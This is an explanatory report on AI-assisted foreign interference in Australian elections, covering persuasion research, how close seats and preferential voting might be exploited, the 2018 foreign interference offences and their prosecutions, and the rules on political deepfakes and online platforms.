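The American midterm elections of November 2026 exposed voters to much more AI content. By early October, Ridout and Franz had tracked $80 million of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political advertisements (*We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, 2026). After the vote, Javaid reported that such advertisements had not swayed voters (*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026). James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes, won a Senate seat in Texas.

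Talarico's win is weak evidence by itself, since the margin might have been larger without the deepfakes. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), which reports on a meeting of researchers held just before the vote, still lists AI's effectiveness as an open question. But if advertisements backed by US$80 million made no obvious difference, a foreign network with a few hundred followers is unlikely to have more effect.

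### Scale and targeting

One reply to the sceptics is that small effects add up when persuasion is cheap. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one American voter costs US$48 to US$74 with AI, compared with US$100 using traditional campaign methods. Unlike the cost of writing a post, these figures include the cost of reaching people. The paper concludes that chatbots probably do not pose a substantial threat yet, because it is hard to get enough people to discuss politics with them, but that the risk is likely to grow as more people use them.

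Political conversations with chatbots are still rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, about six weeks before the midterms. Elections or voting came up in about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude, and only 0.01 per cent included a request for advice on how to vote.

Personal targeting can mean tailoring the message or choosing whom to approach. Tailoring the message has made little difference in experiments. Giving the models information about each person added an average of 0.43 points in the 2025 British experiments. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The detailed profiles that GoLaxy, the Beijing company, compiled may therefore be less useful for persuasion than they appear. Choosing whom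 to approach could help more, since most votes are in seats that are not close.

### A seat won by 1,000 votes

Alkonaisy and colleagues accept that deepfakes may not change which party wins the most seats, but they worry about the results in individual seats with slim margins.

Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 1,000 votes. Every voter who switches takes one vote from A and gives one to B, which cuts the lead by two. If 501 people switch, B wins by two votes. If 2 per cent of those who hold a persuasive conversation switch, the operator needs:

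*501 ÷ 0.02 = 25,050 conversations*

The 2 per cent is an assumption, and the answer is very sensitive to it.

| Share who switch | Where the figure comes from | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Canada and Poland, straight after a conversation | 5,010 |
| 4% | United States, straight after a conversation | 12,525 |
| 2% | Assumption | 25,050 |
| 1.3% | United States, if switches fade over a month as opinions did | About 37,600 |

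A federal electorate has roughly 120,000 enrolled voters, so 25,050 conversations would involve about one in five of them. The figure also depends on everyone in those conversations otherwise preferring A. An operator who could not tell A's supporters from B's would need about twice as many conversations.

At the American estimate of US$48 to US$74 per persuaded voter, 501 switches would cost US$24,000 to US$37,000. The real cost would probably be much higher, because that budget allows only US$1 to US$1.50 for each of the 25,050 conversations, and each one requires finding a stranger in one particular electorate and keeping them talking about politics for nine minutes.

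The operator would also have to guess months ahead which seats would be close, and work in several of them. With so many people involved, somebody would probably show a conversation to a journalist or a candidate. The known operations, including the one behind the Alice Johnson articles, are far smaller. Close seats are therefore vulnerable, but a foreign government would find them hard to exploit. Changing the result in a seat decided by 50 votes would take only 26 voters switching sides, or 1,300 conversations, but such margins are even harder to predict.

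### Compulsory and preferential voting

Where voting is voluntary, a foreign operation can help one side by persuading the other side's supporters to stay at home. Australia fines people who fail to vote without a good reason, and about nine in ten enrolled voters take part. Foreign operators therefore have less to gain from discouraging people or from rousing a party's existing supporters, which is what AI did best in the petition experiments. They could still spread a false polling date or trick people into filling in their ballots incorrectly, but otherwise they have to change voters' minds.

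Compulsory voting also brings people with little interest in politics to the polls. They may be easier to persuade, since the people who knew least about politics changed their views most in Lin and colleagues' experiments, according to Scientific American. But they are probably harder to reach, because they are less likely to follow political accounts or ask a chatbot about an election.

Preferential voting changes which vote switches affect the result. In the House of Representatives, voters number every candidate in order of preference. If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and pass those ballots to each voter's next choice. They repeat this until one candidate has a majority.

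In a seat where the last two candidates are Labor and Liberal, a voter who leaves Labor for the Greens but still ranks Labor above the Liberals does not change the result. But if a One Nation voter keeps that party first and moves the Liberals from fifth place to third, ahead of Labor, the vote switches from Labor to the Liberals in the final count. An operator who understands the system might therefore try to change the lower preferences of people who support small parties and independents.

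Many voters may care less about those lower numbers than about their first choice. A forged how-to-vote card, the leaflet on which a party suggests an order, could change some of those numbers without any conversation. The experiments did not test whether AI shifts a fourth preference more easily than a first.

The order of elimination can also matter. In a seat with three strong candidates, a few hundred first preferences can decide which of them is eliminated, and that candidate's ballots then help choose the winner. A voter who moves from Labor to the Greens could therefore affect the result in such a seat. This gives an operator more ways to influence the seat, but makes it harder to predict which side a change will help.

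### Losing trust without changing a vote

An operation could do damage without changing any votes by leading people to think elections are unfair. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported experts' concern that American voters would fall for fakes and also start to doubt what is real. Simon doubts that AI will swing elections but argues that people's trust could weaken if they think politicians use AI to meddle with elections, even when little or no meddling is taking place.

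The best Australian evidence comes from an Australian National University study, *Artificial Intelligence, False Information, and Electoral Integrity Perceptions* (Biddle, Chernykh and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed 3,608 adults shortly before the May 2025 election and 3,720 just after it; 2,361 people answered both surveys. Before the vote, 43.9 per cent thought AI would make elections less fair and 10.5 per cent thought it would make them fairer. About three-quarters were somewhat or very concerned that AI would make foreign intervention in national elections easier.

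After the vote, 47.3 per cent said that false information about candidates and parties had often or very often circulated online, and 26.7 per cent said that foreign groups had often or very often influenced the results. But 77.9 per cent said that officials had often or very often counted the votes fairly.

These answers are impressions. A voter may well have seen false posts about a candidate, but hardly anyone outside the security agencies could know whether a foreign group had affected the result. The Australian Electoral Commission corrected nine false claims in its disinformation register during the campaign, including one about six million missing ballots, but the claims were only about how the election was run.

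People who said before the election that AI would make elections less fair were less likely than others to be satisfied with Australian democracy afterwards (68.4 per cent against 78.1 per cent). They were also less likely to have confidence in the federal government (38.6 per cent against 47.1 per cent).

The survey cannot show that worry about AI or false information caused the dissatisfaction. People who already distrust the government may also expect the worst of new technology. People who thought government politicians were corrupt were more likely to report frequent false information, as were those who had voted for parties other than Labor, which won the election. Biddle and colleagues say in their analysis that they are not claiming causal effects, but they go further in their conclusion, writing that the quality of information "directly shapes democratic legitimacy".

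Satisfaction with democracy rose over the election period, from 67.1 to 73.3 per cent. It might have risen further without false information, but there was no general collapse of trust that foreign interference could have caused.

Official warnings may themselves do harm. Alkonaisy and colleagues argue that alarming headlines and government inquiries can convince the public that disinformation is everywhere and that it works. A minister who discloses an operation can reduce that risk by saying how many people it reached, or that the number is unknown.

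### Which harms have researchers measured?

Researchers have measured how much conversations with AI change opinions, voting intentions and some actions, and how quickly the changes in opinion fade. The participants were in Britain, North America and Poland, and most were paid. The evidence from Australia concerns what people believe about AI, false information and foreign influence.

Any effect of AI-assisted foreign interference on an Australian vote has to be inferred, by assuming that Australians respond like the people in those experiments and guessing how many of them a hidden campaign would reach. The claim that foreign operations have reduced trust is also an inference. To measure either effect, researchers would need to know who had seen an operation's posts and how those people's views and votes changed compared with those of similar people who had not. Eady and colleagues could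 do this for Russia's 2016 campaign because they had both survey answers and records of what people's Twitter feeds contained. For Australia, social media platforms would have to provide much of the data on what people saw.

Some harms do not depend on persuading the public. If a critic stops speaking in public because a foreign official has threatened her family, surveys of voters and experiments with chatbots would not detect it.

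## Do Australia's foreign interference laws cover operations that use AI?

Australia's foreign interference offences cover operations that use AI, because they apply whatever technology is used. Proving an offence is harder, because prosecutors have to link the operation both to a foreign government and to a person they can bring before a court. Many of the people who use AI this way work from countries where Australian police cannot arrest them. By September 2026, courts had convicted two people of these offences, neither for publishing anything online.

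### The 2018 laws

Before 2018, Australia had laws against spying and bribery but no specific crime of secretly working for a foreign government to influence politics. Pressure to create one grew during 2017, as ASIO warned about the scale of interference and Labor senator Sam Dastyari was criticised for his dealings with a Chinese businessman who donated to political parties. That December, Malcolm Turnbull's government introduced its foreign interference bills and Dastyari announced that he would leave parliament.

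The main result was the *National Security Legislation Amendment (Espionage and Foreign Interference) Act 2018*, which also amended the law on intercepting communications. It created 28 offences covering sabotage, espionage, foreign interference and the theft of trade secrets, according to LSJ Online's *Strong laws and a free press*, an article for lawyers. Some replaced very narrow laws, such as the old sabotage offence, which protected only defence facilities, according to the government's explanation of the bill on the Federal Register of Legislation.

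Labor supported the package after a parliamentary inquiry recommended changes. SBS's *Foreign interference inquiry findings* lists several, including a defence for journalists, a clear definition of "foreign political organisation" and a rule that merely embarrassing Australia does not count as prejudicing its national security. The definition and the rule on embarrassment are now in the law.

### What prosecutors have to prove

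The foreign interference offences are in Division 92 of the Criminal Code, the main federal criminal statute. In the version in force on 18 February 2026, the general offence has three elements besides the conduct (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, *Criminal Code Act 1995*, 2026).

The conduct must be linked to a *foreign principal*, the legal term for a foreign government, a body tied to one, or certain other organisations, including foreign political parties and terrorist groups. The accused must have acted on its behalf or in collaboration with it, or it must have directed, funded or supervised the conduct. A company counts as a foreign principal if, for example, a foreign government owns more than half its shares or its directors are used to following that government's wishes. A private contractor may not meet that test, but its staff are still covered when they work for a foreign government.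 The accused need not have had a particular foreign principal in mind, so being unsure which government was paying is no defence.

The accused must also have intended, or been reckless about, at least one of four effects:

- influencing a political or governmental process of the Commonwealth, a state or a territory
- influencing how somebody exercises an Australian democratic or political right, such as voting
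- supporting a foreign principal's intelligence activities
- prejudicing Australia's national security, which includes its political, military and economic relations with other countries.

An operation can be an offence even if none of these effects happens, so a prosecution could go ahead even if researchers could not show that the operation changed a single vote. The list does not include local councils, and The Strategist's *2018 offences should be retained in a new age of espionage* describes extending protection to them as a sensible refinement.

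Finally, some part of the conduct must be covert or deceptive, or involve a threat of serious harm or a demand with menaces. Publishing under an invented author such as Alice Johnson is deceptive even if the content is true. The Code's definition of deception also includes making a computer respond in a way the person is not authorised to cause. This might cover software that opens fake accounts in bulk, but a court would have to decide whether breaking a platform's rules is enough to make the response unauthorised.

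| Offence | State of mind | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional foreign interference | Intends one of the effects | 20 years |
| Reckless foreign interference | Is reckless about causing one of them | 15 years |
| Preparing for foreign interference | Intends to prepare for or plan an offence | 10 years |
| Supporting a foreign intelligence agency, or funding or taking funds from one | Knows what the agency is | 15 years |
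| The same | Is reckless about what the agency is | 10 years |

A person is reckless if they know there is a substantial risk and take it without justification. For the offences in the last two rows, prosecutors who can trace a propagandist's pay to an intelligence agency do not have to prove that anyone meant to influence anything.

The intentional and reckless offences each have a second version, with the same penalties, for attempts to influence a particular person. In those cases, it is enough that the accused hid the foreign link from the target or failed to disclose it. A consultant who urges a senator to change her vote without mentioning that a foreign government is paying him could commit this offence.

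Someone who uses a language model to write 10,000 deceptive posts for a foreign government is in the same legal position as someone who hires people to write them. Software cannot be a defendant, so prosecutors always need a person to charge. If an AI agent invented a false identity without specific instructions to do so, prosecutors would have to show that its operator at least knew there was a substantial risk of it doing that. This would be easy to show if the operator had asked for a network of fake Australians, and harder if the operator had only told the agent to "build support" for a policy.

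### Acts committed overseas

The offences apply to Australian citizens and residents wherever they are. They apply to anyone else, such as a foreign officer working abroad, only if some of the conduct occurs in Australia. An effect in Australia is not enough, because the Code counts a result only if it is an element of the offence, and foreign interference does not require a result.

Under a rule on electronic communications, anyone who sends a message from outside Australia to a point inside it, or causes one to be sent, is treated as having acted partly in Australia. The rule clearly covers a message from Tehran to a phone in Brisbane. It is less clear whether it covers an article that an operator in Tehran uploads to a server in London and someone in Brisbane opens a week later. A prosecutor could argue that the operator caused the server to send the article to Brisbane, while the defence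 would argue that the reader caused it.

The main espionage offences apply whether or not any conduct or result occurs in Australia. Parliament could extend the foreign interference offences in the same way. This would settle the argument over servers, but it would not make it easier to arrest an officer in Tehran.

The attorney-general must also consent in writing before a foreign interference case can go to committal, the step that sends the accused to trial. Police can arrest and charge a suspect before the attorney-general consents.

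### The register of foreign influence

Foreign influence is lawful, but some people who carry it out must declare it. The Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme began in December 2018 under a separate Act. It covers people who lobby, publish material or distribute money in Australia on behalf of a foreign government, a foreign political organisation, or a company or individual closely tied to a foreign government, if the aim is to influence politics or government. They must sign a public register within 14 days and disclose the foreign connection in what they publish. Deliberately avoiding registration is punishable by up to five years in prison. The exemptions include the official work of diplomats, legal representation, humanitarian aid and religious activity.

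The duty to register does not depend on deception. An advertising agency in Melbourne that makes AI-generated videos for a foreign ministry to try to change Australian policy would have to register even if every video was accurate. The scheme's weakness is that it relies on people to register themselves, and anyone running a covert campaign has a reason not to.

Parliament's intelligence committee reported in March 2024 that the scheme had serious flaws and was not achieving what Parliament intended. Turnbull, whose government created it, had complained to the committee that the register listed nobody connected to the United Front Work Department, the Chinese Communist Party body that cultivates supporters abroad, though he believed there were such people to list. The 2026 review of the foreign interference offences covered only the Criminal Code, not the scheme.

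### Three cases

**An Australian secretly paid to publish AI videos.** Suppose a foreign government pays a woman in Adelaide A$5,000 a month to publish AI-made videos attacking a candidate, and she tells her followers that nobody pays her. Her conduct fits the offence well because a foreign principal funds her, she wants to influence voters, and she lies about the money. Police can also arrest her because she is in Australia.

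Prosecutors would be most likely to fail at proving what she knew. A careful government would pay her through a marketing agency in a third country, and she could say she thought it was ordinary commercial work. Prosecutors would need evidence from messages, odd payment arrangements or a witness to show that she at least recognised a substantial risk that a government was behind it. If she had kept quiet about the money instead of lying, they might also have to argue that her silence made her conduct "covert".

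Labelling the videos as AI-made would not protect her, because viewers still wouldn't know who paid for them. If she named the government on every video, she would no longer be concealing its role. Her work would then count as foreign influence, and she would have to register. The closest real example is the pro-Russian influencers ASIO warned about in 2025, but none of the known charges involves them.

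The owners of the Vietnamese-run Facebook pages want advertising money. They may well realise that a false story could affect someone's vote, but as far as anyone has shown, they have no foreign principal, so the offence does not apply. If a foreign official paid one of them to run particular stories, the offence could apply to both from then on, although the owner would have to know that the client might be a government.

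Leaving these pages out makes sense because, without the foreign link, an offence with a maximum sentence of 20 years could cover anyone who misled an Australian voter. Other laws and the platforms' own rules have to deal with commercial fakes.

A foreign intelligence officer who uses a chatbot from abroad to pose as dozens of Australians during an election campaign meets every element of the foreign interference offence, provided some of the messages go to people in Australia. Proving who the officer is would be harder. In the Alice Johnson case, OpenAI's records linked the activity to a country, but a court needs a named person and evidence that this person used the chatbot. ASIO might have that evidence but be unwilling to reveal it. Judges can close a hearing to the public on national security grounds, but the accused must still have a fair chance to answer the evidence.

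The operators sent the Alice Johnson articles to publications outside Australia, which would again raise the question about servers. The defence could also argue that the intended audience was in Washington, since the campaign was mostly about other subjects. Even with a perfect case, prosecutors would need the officer to travel to Australia or to a country willing to extradite, and few governments would hand over an officer who had followed orders.

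### Responses that do not need a trial

When an arrest is impossible, the government can turn to measures that it can impose without proving a crime in court.

Australia can expel diplomats, as it did Iran's ambassador in August 2025. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a country can do this without giving a reason, so it does not have to reveal any intelligence. Expulsion works against officers who recruit people or make threats from an embassy, but it would not have stopped the Alice Johnson operation, whose staff could do all their work in Iran.

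Australia can sanction people abroad. The foreign minister can ban a named person from travelling to Australia, freeze any assets they have in the country and make it a crime for Australians to do business with them. In March 2022, Australia sanctioned ten people for promoting pro-Kremlin propaganda and encouraging hostility towards Ukraine. Sanctions may have little effect on a salaried officer with no assets in Australia, but a company that sells influence operations has more to lose because it needs clients, software and banks.

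In November 2025, after ASIO had linked Iran to the arson attacks, Parliament passed a law that allows the government to list foreign state bodies as sponsors of terrorism. The government listed Iran's Revolutionary Guards the same month. It could not list a body for propaganda alone, because the law is about terrorist acts. But people in Australia who help a listed body or take its money risk prosecution under terrorism law, which may deter some from working on its media campaigns.

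### Who has been charged

The first person charged was Di Sanh "Sunny" Duong, in November 2020. Police had investigated him for a year, according to the Australian Federal Police's *First sentence for foreign interference handed down* (2024). Early in the pandemic, he had organised a donation of more than A$37,000 to a Melbourne hospital from members of the Vietnamese, Cambodian and Lao communities, who thought it was simply charity. AAP's *First man jailed for foreign interference in Australia* reports that he used the novelty cheque, on behalf of the Chinese Communist Party, to get closer to a federal cabinet minister he thought might become prime minister.

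Alexander Csergo, a marketing executive in Shanghai, met two people he knew as Ken and Evelyn after they contacted him on LinkedIn. They paid him in envelopes of cash for reports on subjects such as AUKUS and critical minerals, according to Taipei Times' *Australia jails man who compiled reports for China* (2026). He returned to Australia in 2023 with a "shopping list" of topics from Ken, and that April the Australian Federal Police's *Australian man charged with foreign interference* (2023) announced that he had been charged with reckless foreign interference.

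AP's *Australian jury convicts Sydney business consultant over deals with suspected Chinese spies* (2026) says the jury found that Csergo should have suspected the pair were working for China's security ministry. That wording makes the test sound easier to meet than it is, because recklessness requires that a person noticed the risk, and someone who merely should have noticed it is only careless.

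| Charged | Accused | Conduct | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Di Sanh Duong | Preparing to influence a federal minister | 2 years 9 months |
| April 2023 | Alexander Csergo | Selling reports to suspected Chinese agents | 3 years 6 months |
| August 2025 | A Chinese woman in Canberra | Allegedly gathering information on a Buddhist association for Chinese police | – |
| February 2026 | A Chinese man and woman | Allegedly working with her | – |
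| August 2026 | A Russian-Australian man | Allegedly trying to pass Ukrainian military information to Russia | – |

The Australian Federal Police counted the two people arrested in February 2026 as the fourth and fifth charged with foreign interference since 2018. The case of a Russian-Australian man who had served in Ukraine's armed forces brings the total to at least six. He is charged with attempted intentional interference, according to AAP's *Russian-Australian man accused of foreign interference* (2026). He allegedly tried to pass Ukrainian military intelligence to Russia, according to New Vision's *Australia charges man with trying to pass Ukraine military intel to Russia* (2026).

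None of these cases, as reported, involves AI-made material or posts aimed at the public. The accused used the internet to meet people and exchange messages. Csergo's work is the closest to something AI could now do. He said much of what he wrote was publicly available, and a language model can summarise public material on AUKUS in minutes. But the spies still needed a person to target individuals in the intelligence community, the prime minister's office, the judiciary and elsewhere, which ASIO's Mike Burgess said they also wanted Csergo to do.

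Prosecutions have also been slow. Duong and Csergo each waited more than three years between charge and sentence, whereas a federal election campaign lasts little more than a month. The courts could therefore punish someone for interfering in a campaign, but only too late to protect the vote. Both men received about a quarter of the maximum sentence for their offence, and Duong became eligible for release after 12 months.

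### Too broad, or too rarely used?

The most thorough criticism of the laws comes from Jake Blight, the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM), who reviews security laws and has access to classified material. The attorney-general tabled his report, INSLM's *Espionage, Foreign Interference and Related Offences* (2026), on 23 July 2026. Blight found that most of the offences remain necessary but that parts of the law are too broad, too complicated or redundant, and he made 20 recommendations.

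Blight objects to the preparatory offence because the main offence of foreign interference already covers very early steps. Under the main offence, conduct need only be meant to influence, so a separate offence of preparing for it makes a crime of "preparing to prepare". He cited Duong, who had arranged a photo opportunity with a minister in case the minister later rose higher. Blight wants Parliament to repeal the preparatory offence, for which a court jailed Duong. By his reasoning, repeal would make little difference to prosecutors, because they could often charge the same conduct under the main offence. They would, however, have to prove that the conduct was covert, deceptive or threatening, which the preparatory offence does not require at that stage.

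He also told LSJ Online that the meaning of "covert" is unclear. Courts have had to consider whether it means sinister or merely secretive, and businesses often keep dealings secret for ordinary commercial reasons. The uncertainty also affects journalists, who promise confidentiality to sources. INSLM's *Call for stronger laws on transnational repression* recommends making clear that confidentiality in the normal course of professional journalism does not bring that work within the foreign interference offences.

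The evidence of a chilling effect on lawful speech mainly concerns espionage. Under one espionage offence, a person can be jailed for up to 20 years for dealing with information that reaches a foreign principal if they were reckless about harming national security. Blight pointed out that anything posted on the internet reaches a foreign principal, and he said small news outlets without large legal budgets avoid national security stories because of this risk. Nobody can count the stories that went unwritten, but the wording of the offence makes the fear reasonable. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, supports most of his recommendations.

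People who think the laws are too weak can point out that there have been only two convictions in eight years, although Burgess and successive ministers have described the threat as one of the most serious facing the country. The Strategist argues for keeping the 2018 offences, with refinements, because state-sponsored economic espionage is growing. Some submissions asked Blight to drop the foreign-power element from an offence he was proposing, to make it easier to prosecute. He refused, saying "The fact they're hard to prove isn't a problem" because the offences are so serious.

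Officials tend to present prosecution as only one of their tools. After Csergo's sentencing, Australian Federal Police assistant commissioner Sandra Booth said the best defence against foreign interference was community awareness, according to the Taipei Times. This makes sense because a timely warning can end an operation long before anyone could prove a crime. But these successes mostly stay secret, so the public cannot tell whether the small number of trials reflects good prevention or missed cases.

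### Changes that may come in 2027

Blight's report is the most likely basis for any changes to the offences in 2027. The government had not responded to the report when he spoke to LSJ Online, but he hoped it would before his term ended in November 2026. It had already accepted a related recommendation from his earlier review of secrecy laws and put a bill before Parliament.

He thinks the law most needs an offence of coerced repatriation, which would apply when a foreign government pressures someone into leaving Australia, usually by threatening relatives overseas. Human trafficking laws do not fit because they are written for travel that someone else arranges, and these victims book their own flights out of fear.

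He also proposes a higher maximum penalty for any serious federal crime committed on behalf of a foreign principal or at its direction. This could matter more for operations that use AI, because it would apply to hired criminals as well as spies. For example, a gang that used cloned voices to threaten a dissident by phone could face a longer sentence if prosecutors proved that a foreign government had ordered the calls.

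None of the main recommendations is specifically about AI. Blight would keep requiring a foreign link, so the foreign interference offences would still not cover the pages that invent political quarrels for advertising money.

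## What rules apply to fake political content and the platforms that carry it?

Australian federal electoral law lets people lie about a candidate. It forbids misleading voters about how to cast a vote and requires many political advertisements to name whoever authorised them, but neither rule bans a deepfake of a politician announcing an invented tax. The day after Wong's speech, Parliament passed a digital duty of care, which requires online platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The duty mainly concerns violence, abuse and material that endangers children, so it probably does little about political lies.

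### What federal electoral law forbids

Section 329 of the Commonwealth Electoral Act makes it an offence during an election period to publish material likely to mislead voters "in relation to the casting of a vote". In 1981 the High Court held that similar words covered the act of voting, not deciding whom to vote for. A post giving the wrong polling date can therefore be an offence, but a post falsely accusing a candidate of taking bribes is not.

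In 2019 the Liberal Party displayed Chinese-language signs at polling places in Melbourne. The signs used the Australian Electoral Commission's purple and white and said the correct way to vote was to put 1 beside the Liberal candidate. The Federal Court found the signs likely to mislead voters, but let the election results stand because the signs had probably not changed them.

Section 321D requires paid electoral advertisements, printed leaflets and anything a party or candidate publishes to state who authorised them. Unpaid posts by ordinary people are exempt, as is material whose main purpose is not to influence votes. The owners of the Vietnamese-run Facebook pages could argue that they are exempt because their main purpose is to earn advertising money. Foreign campaigners have been banned from authorising electoral material since 2022, but a covert operator would not have used a real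 name even before the ban.

The Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on democracy*, a chapter of a 2024 Senate committee report, records the AEC's advice that AI-made content, such as a deepfake, does not breach section 321D if it carries the right authorisation. The AEC also said it had only "limited powers to investigate or take action" when someone uses AI to disrupt an election. No law requires a label on AI-made electoral content, so the AEC would depend on others to identify it.

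A set of videos that spread on Facebook in September 2026 shows how much these rules leave out. The clips appeared to show Australian MPs raising contentious policies in parliament, but Summers found in *Fake parliament clips stir up concern over contentious policies* that AI had generated them and that the politicians did not exist. The clips did not mislead anyone about how to vote, and no election was under way. Nobody could sue for defamation either, because the MPs were invented.

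A politician can sue over a false accusation, but that takes months and requires an identifiable defendant. The law is stricter about sexual deepfakes, which people have used to harass women in politics. Sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult without their consent has been a federal crime since 2024.

### South Australia's ban on misleading advertisements

South Australia has banned misleading election advertisements since 1985. Anyone who authorises an advertisement commits an offence if it presents as fact a statement that is "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent". The maximum fine is A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a company. People have a defence if they had no part in deciding the content and could not reasonably have known it was false.

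The state's electoral commissioner can ask the advertiser to withdraw the advertisement and publish a retraction, and can seek a Supreme Court order if the advertiser refuses. During a campaign, these powers matter more than a small fine months later.

Suppose an advertisement uses a deepfake of an opposition leader promising to close a hospital. Federal law would allow it if it carried an authorisation. In a South Australian election it would probably be an offence, because the video presents as fact something she never said. An advertisement predicting that she would ruin the hospitals would be legal, because that is an opinion about the future. South Australia's ban covers only advertisements in state elections, so it would not help a federal candidate in Adelaide.

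The Australian Capital Territory has since adopted a similar law. The federal Parliament passed one in 1983 but repealed it the next year, after a parliamentary committee concluded that it was unworkable. In November 2024, the Albanese government introduced a bill based on South Australia's law but did not bring it to a vote before the 2025 election. *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* had urged the government to start instead from the Stop the Lies Bill, introduced in 2023 by another independent, Zali Steggall.

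New South Wales votes in March 2027. Its parliament was due to debate a petition for truth in political advertising laws, with more than 31,000 signatures, on 12 November 2026, according to The Point's opinion piece *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026). The Point is an outlet of the Australia Institute, a think tank that supports such laws.

South Australia's law was written for domestic campaigns. It works because party officials put their names on advertisements and have reputations to lose, unlike someone running a fake news site from another country.

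### The voluntary code and the dropped bill

Electoral law deals with the people who publish. For the platforms, the government first relied on a voluntary code, which the industry association DIGI launched in February 2021. Signatories included Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter (now X). They promised to reduce the risk of harm from disinformation and misinformation (false content, whether spread knowingly or not) and to report each year on their efforts. Each company chose its own measures, and most of the other commitments were optional.

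During the 2023 referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament, X had no working channel for users to report electoral misinformation. After a complaint from the advocacy group Reset.Tech Australia, DIGI removed X as a signatory to the code. Removal was the heaviest penalty available, and it left X with fewer obligations than before.

The government responded with a bill to give the media regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, legal powers to back up the code. The regulator could have demanded information from platforms, approved enforceable codes and set its own standards if those codes failed. Breaking a standard could have cost a company up to 5 per cent of its global turnover.

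The bill defined misinformation as content that was reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive, and likely to contribute to serious harm, including harm to the integrity of an election. It became disinformation if there were grounds to suspect that the person spreading it meant to deceive, or if it spread through "inauthentic behaviour" such as networks of fake accounts. The regulator could have made platforms remove posts or block users only for disinformation involving inauthentic behaviour. The bill exempted news, satire and reasonable academic, artistic or religious material.

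The exception for inauthentic behaviour could have helped against a foreign network spreading a false story about ballot papers. It would have helped less against the Alice Johnson articles, which were largely accurate and did no obvious serious harm. The Vietnamese-run pages made up quarrels, but outside an election it would also be hard to show that any one of these stories was likely to cause serious harm.

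The bill passed the House of Representatives in November 2024 but did not have majority support in the Senate. The Coalition called it censorship. The Greens also opposed it, arguing that it exempted large media companies, left too much to the platforms and did little about bots. Several independents objected too. On 24 November, the communications minister, Michelle Rowland, announced that the government would not proceed with it.

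### Two committees on deepfakes

While the misinformation bill was failing, the Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence was considering narrower rules for AI. It published its interim report in October 2024. The first recommendation, reproduced in *Fakes* (2024), a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw, was that the government introduce voluntary codes on watermarks and content credentials before the next federal election. The second was a "thorough review" of stronger options, including mandatory codes for AI developers and platforms, and a ban on political deepfakes during election periods.

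The committee had evidence that such bans can at least give officials a rule to enforce. South Korea bans deepfake campaign videos in the 90 days before an election, and its election commission detected 388 items that broke the ban before the April 2024 vote. The figure also shows that many people ignored the ban. Timing is a particular problem for Australia because so many people vote early. The committee cited a warning that if a deepfake were released during early voting, politicians would find it extremely hard to respond before anyone had voted.

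The Australian Greens complained in additional comments that the report set out the risks but proposed no urgent remedies for an election then expected in May 2025. The two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, were more cautious. In their *Dissenting report*, they did not oppose the voluntary codes in principle but reserved the Coalition's final position.

The American election in November 2024 weakened the case for urgency. The committee's final report (Parliament of Australia, *Introduction and background*) concluded that AI did not appear to have significantly affected the campaign or its outcome, and noted relatively few reports of deepfakes.

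The Australian Government (2026) responded to both reports in a single document dated March 2026, 17 months after the interim report and ten months after the election that the voluntary codes were supposed to protect. By then, another parliamentary committee had taken up the subject.

The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence released its final report on 24 November 2026, the day of Wong's speech. In *Wong pleads for Australians not to abandon the US*, a live blog of parliament that day, Remeikis (2026) wrote that the report recommended action on political deepfakes and protection for people's likenesses. A consumer educator quoted in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* welcomed the committee's view that people need more control over how AI-generated content uses their image, voice and likeness. The report made more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law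 yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

A law giving people control over their likeness would have let the MP Helen Haines demand the removal of AI-made pictures of her in a wheelchair, which foreign-run pages had posted. She could have objected because they used her face, without proving that they had damaged her reputation or might change a vote. Parliament would need to exempt satire, or politicians could use the law to suppress cartoons and sketches that make fun of them. It would also have to decide who may complain, since a candidate in the last week of a campaign may not have time to track down copies of a video.

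A likeness law protects only real people. It would not cover the invented MPs in the fake parliament clips, the face of an invented journalist, or most text. A foreign government could avoid the law by inventing people, which AI has made easy, although an invented senator is less useful for discrediting a real one.

### What the digital duty of care covers

Labor negotiated its online safety bill with the minor parties for months. *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (The Queenslander, 2026) reported that on 24 November it reached a deal with the Greens that gave the bill enough votes in the Senate. Parliament passed the bill the next day. It still needed the governor-general's assent, a formality, to become law, and *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) called it a "pending law" after the vote.

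The duty applies to social media, gaming, app and AI chatbot providers, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. They must protect users from "seriously harmful material and conduct". Smalley reports that this includes threats of violence and rape, and that under-18s get further protection from pornography and material about suicide and eating disorders. Companies must assess their risks in writing each year and identify major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new harms.

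A company that fails to comply with Australia's online safety law can be fined up to 5 per cent of its global revenue, and users can sue it, according to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine for a company with global revenue of US$200 billion would be US$10 billion.

Neither Smalley nor Telecompaper lists disinformation or foreign interference among the harms. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's inquiry report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), has headings on fake nudes, cyberbullying and abuse of adults, but on neither of these subjects. The omission makes political sense, because adding political falsehoods would have revived the argument that sank the misinformation bill.

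Some foreign interference will still fall within the duty because of its form. If a foreign government's agents use fake accounts to threaten a dissident in Melbourne with violence, the platform has to deal with the threats regardless of who sent them. That may help her more than a criminal investigation that can't trace the senders beyond an overseas server. The platform has no similar reason to act on a polite article published under a false name.

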